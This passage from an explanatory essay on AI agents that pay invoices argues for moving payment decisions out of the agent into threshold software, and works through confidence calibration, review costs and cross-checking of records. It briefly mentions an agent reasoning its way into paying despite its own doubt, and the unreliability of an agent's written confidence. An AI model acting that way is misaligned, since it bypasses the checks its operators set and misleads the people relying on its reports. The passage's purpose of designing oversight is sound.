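The remedy is to take the decision away from the agent. The agent reports its confidence, and ordinary software holds the payment if the figure is below the threshold. The agent then can't reason its way into paying despite its own doubt. This still requires an informative figure, and what the agent writes may not be the best source for one. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that signals from a model's internal activity were far more reliable than what it wrote. Using those signals requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of closed models don't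 have.

### Errors that give no cue

An agent has no reason to doubt a source error that looks plausible. The result that Zhao and colleagues proved for customer records applies to the agent's stated confidence as well as to its actions. If a wrong amount looks like every right one, the agent will be equally confident in both. Signals from inside the model don't help either, because the model has no information that distinguishes the wrong amount from the right ones.

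The agent can still be calibrated by relying on past error rates. If a company's invoices had the same error rates as the clinical databases, the agent could state 99.7% confidence in typed amounts and 93.4% in amounts that someone had found in contracts and emails. If an error would lose $5,000, reviewing a typed amount would save about $8 on average, so the agent should pay without asking. Reviewing an amount found in a contract or email would save about $184. The software around the agent can supply these confidence figures from past data without using the model.

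An outside check can help the agent tell which records to doubt. In the earlier example, where 1% of the invoices and 1% of the purchase orders had wrong amounts, about 200 of the 10,000 pairs disagreed. Without comparing the two, the agent should be 99% confident in every invoice, and under the rule it would ask about all 10,000, at a cost of $200,000. The comparison should lower its confidence in the conflicting invoices to about 50%. Asking about only those costs about $4,000 and sends nearly all of the wrong amounts to a reviewer. But if a clerk copied one record from the other, the two will match even when the amount is wrong, and the agent will pay it with more confidence than before.
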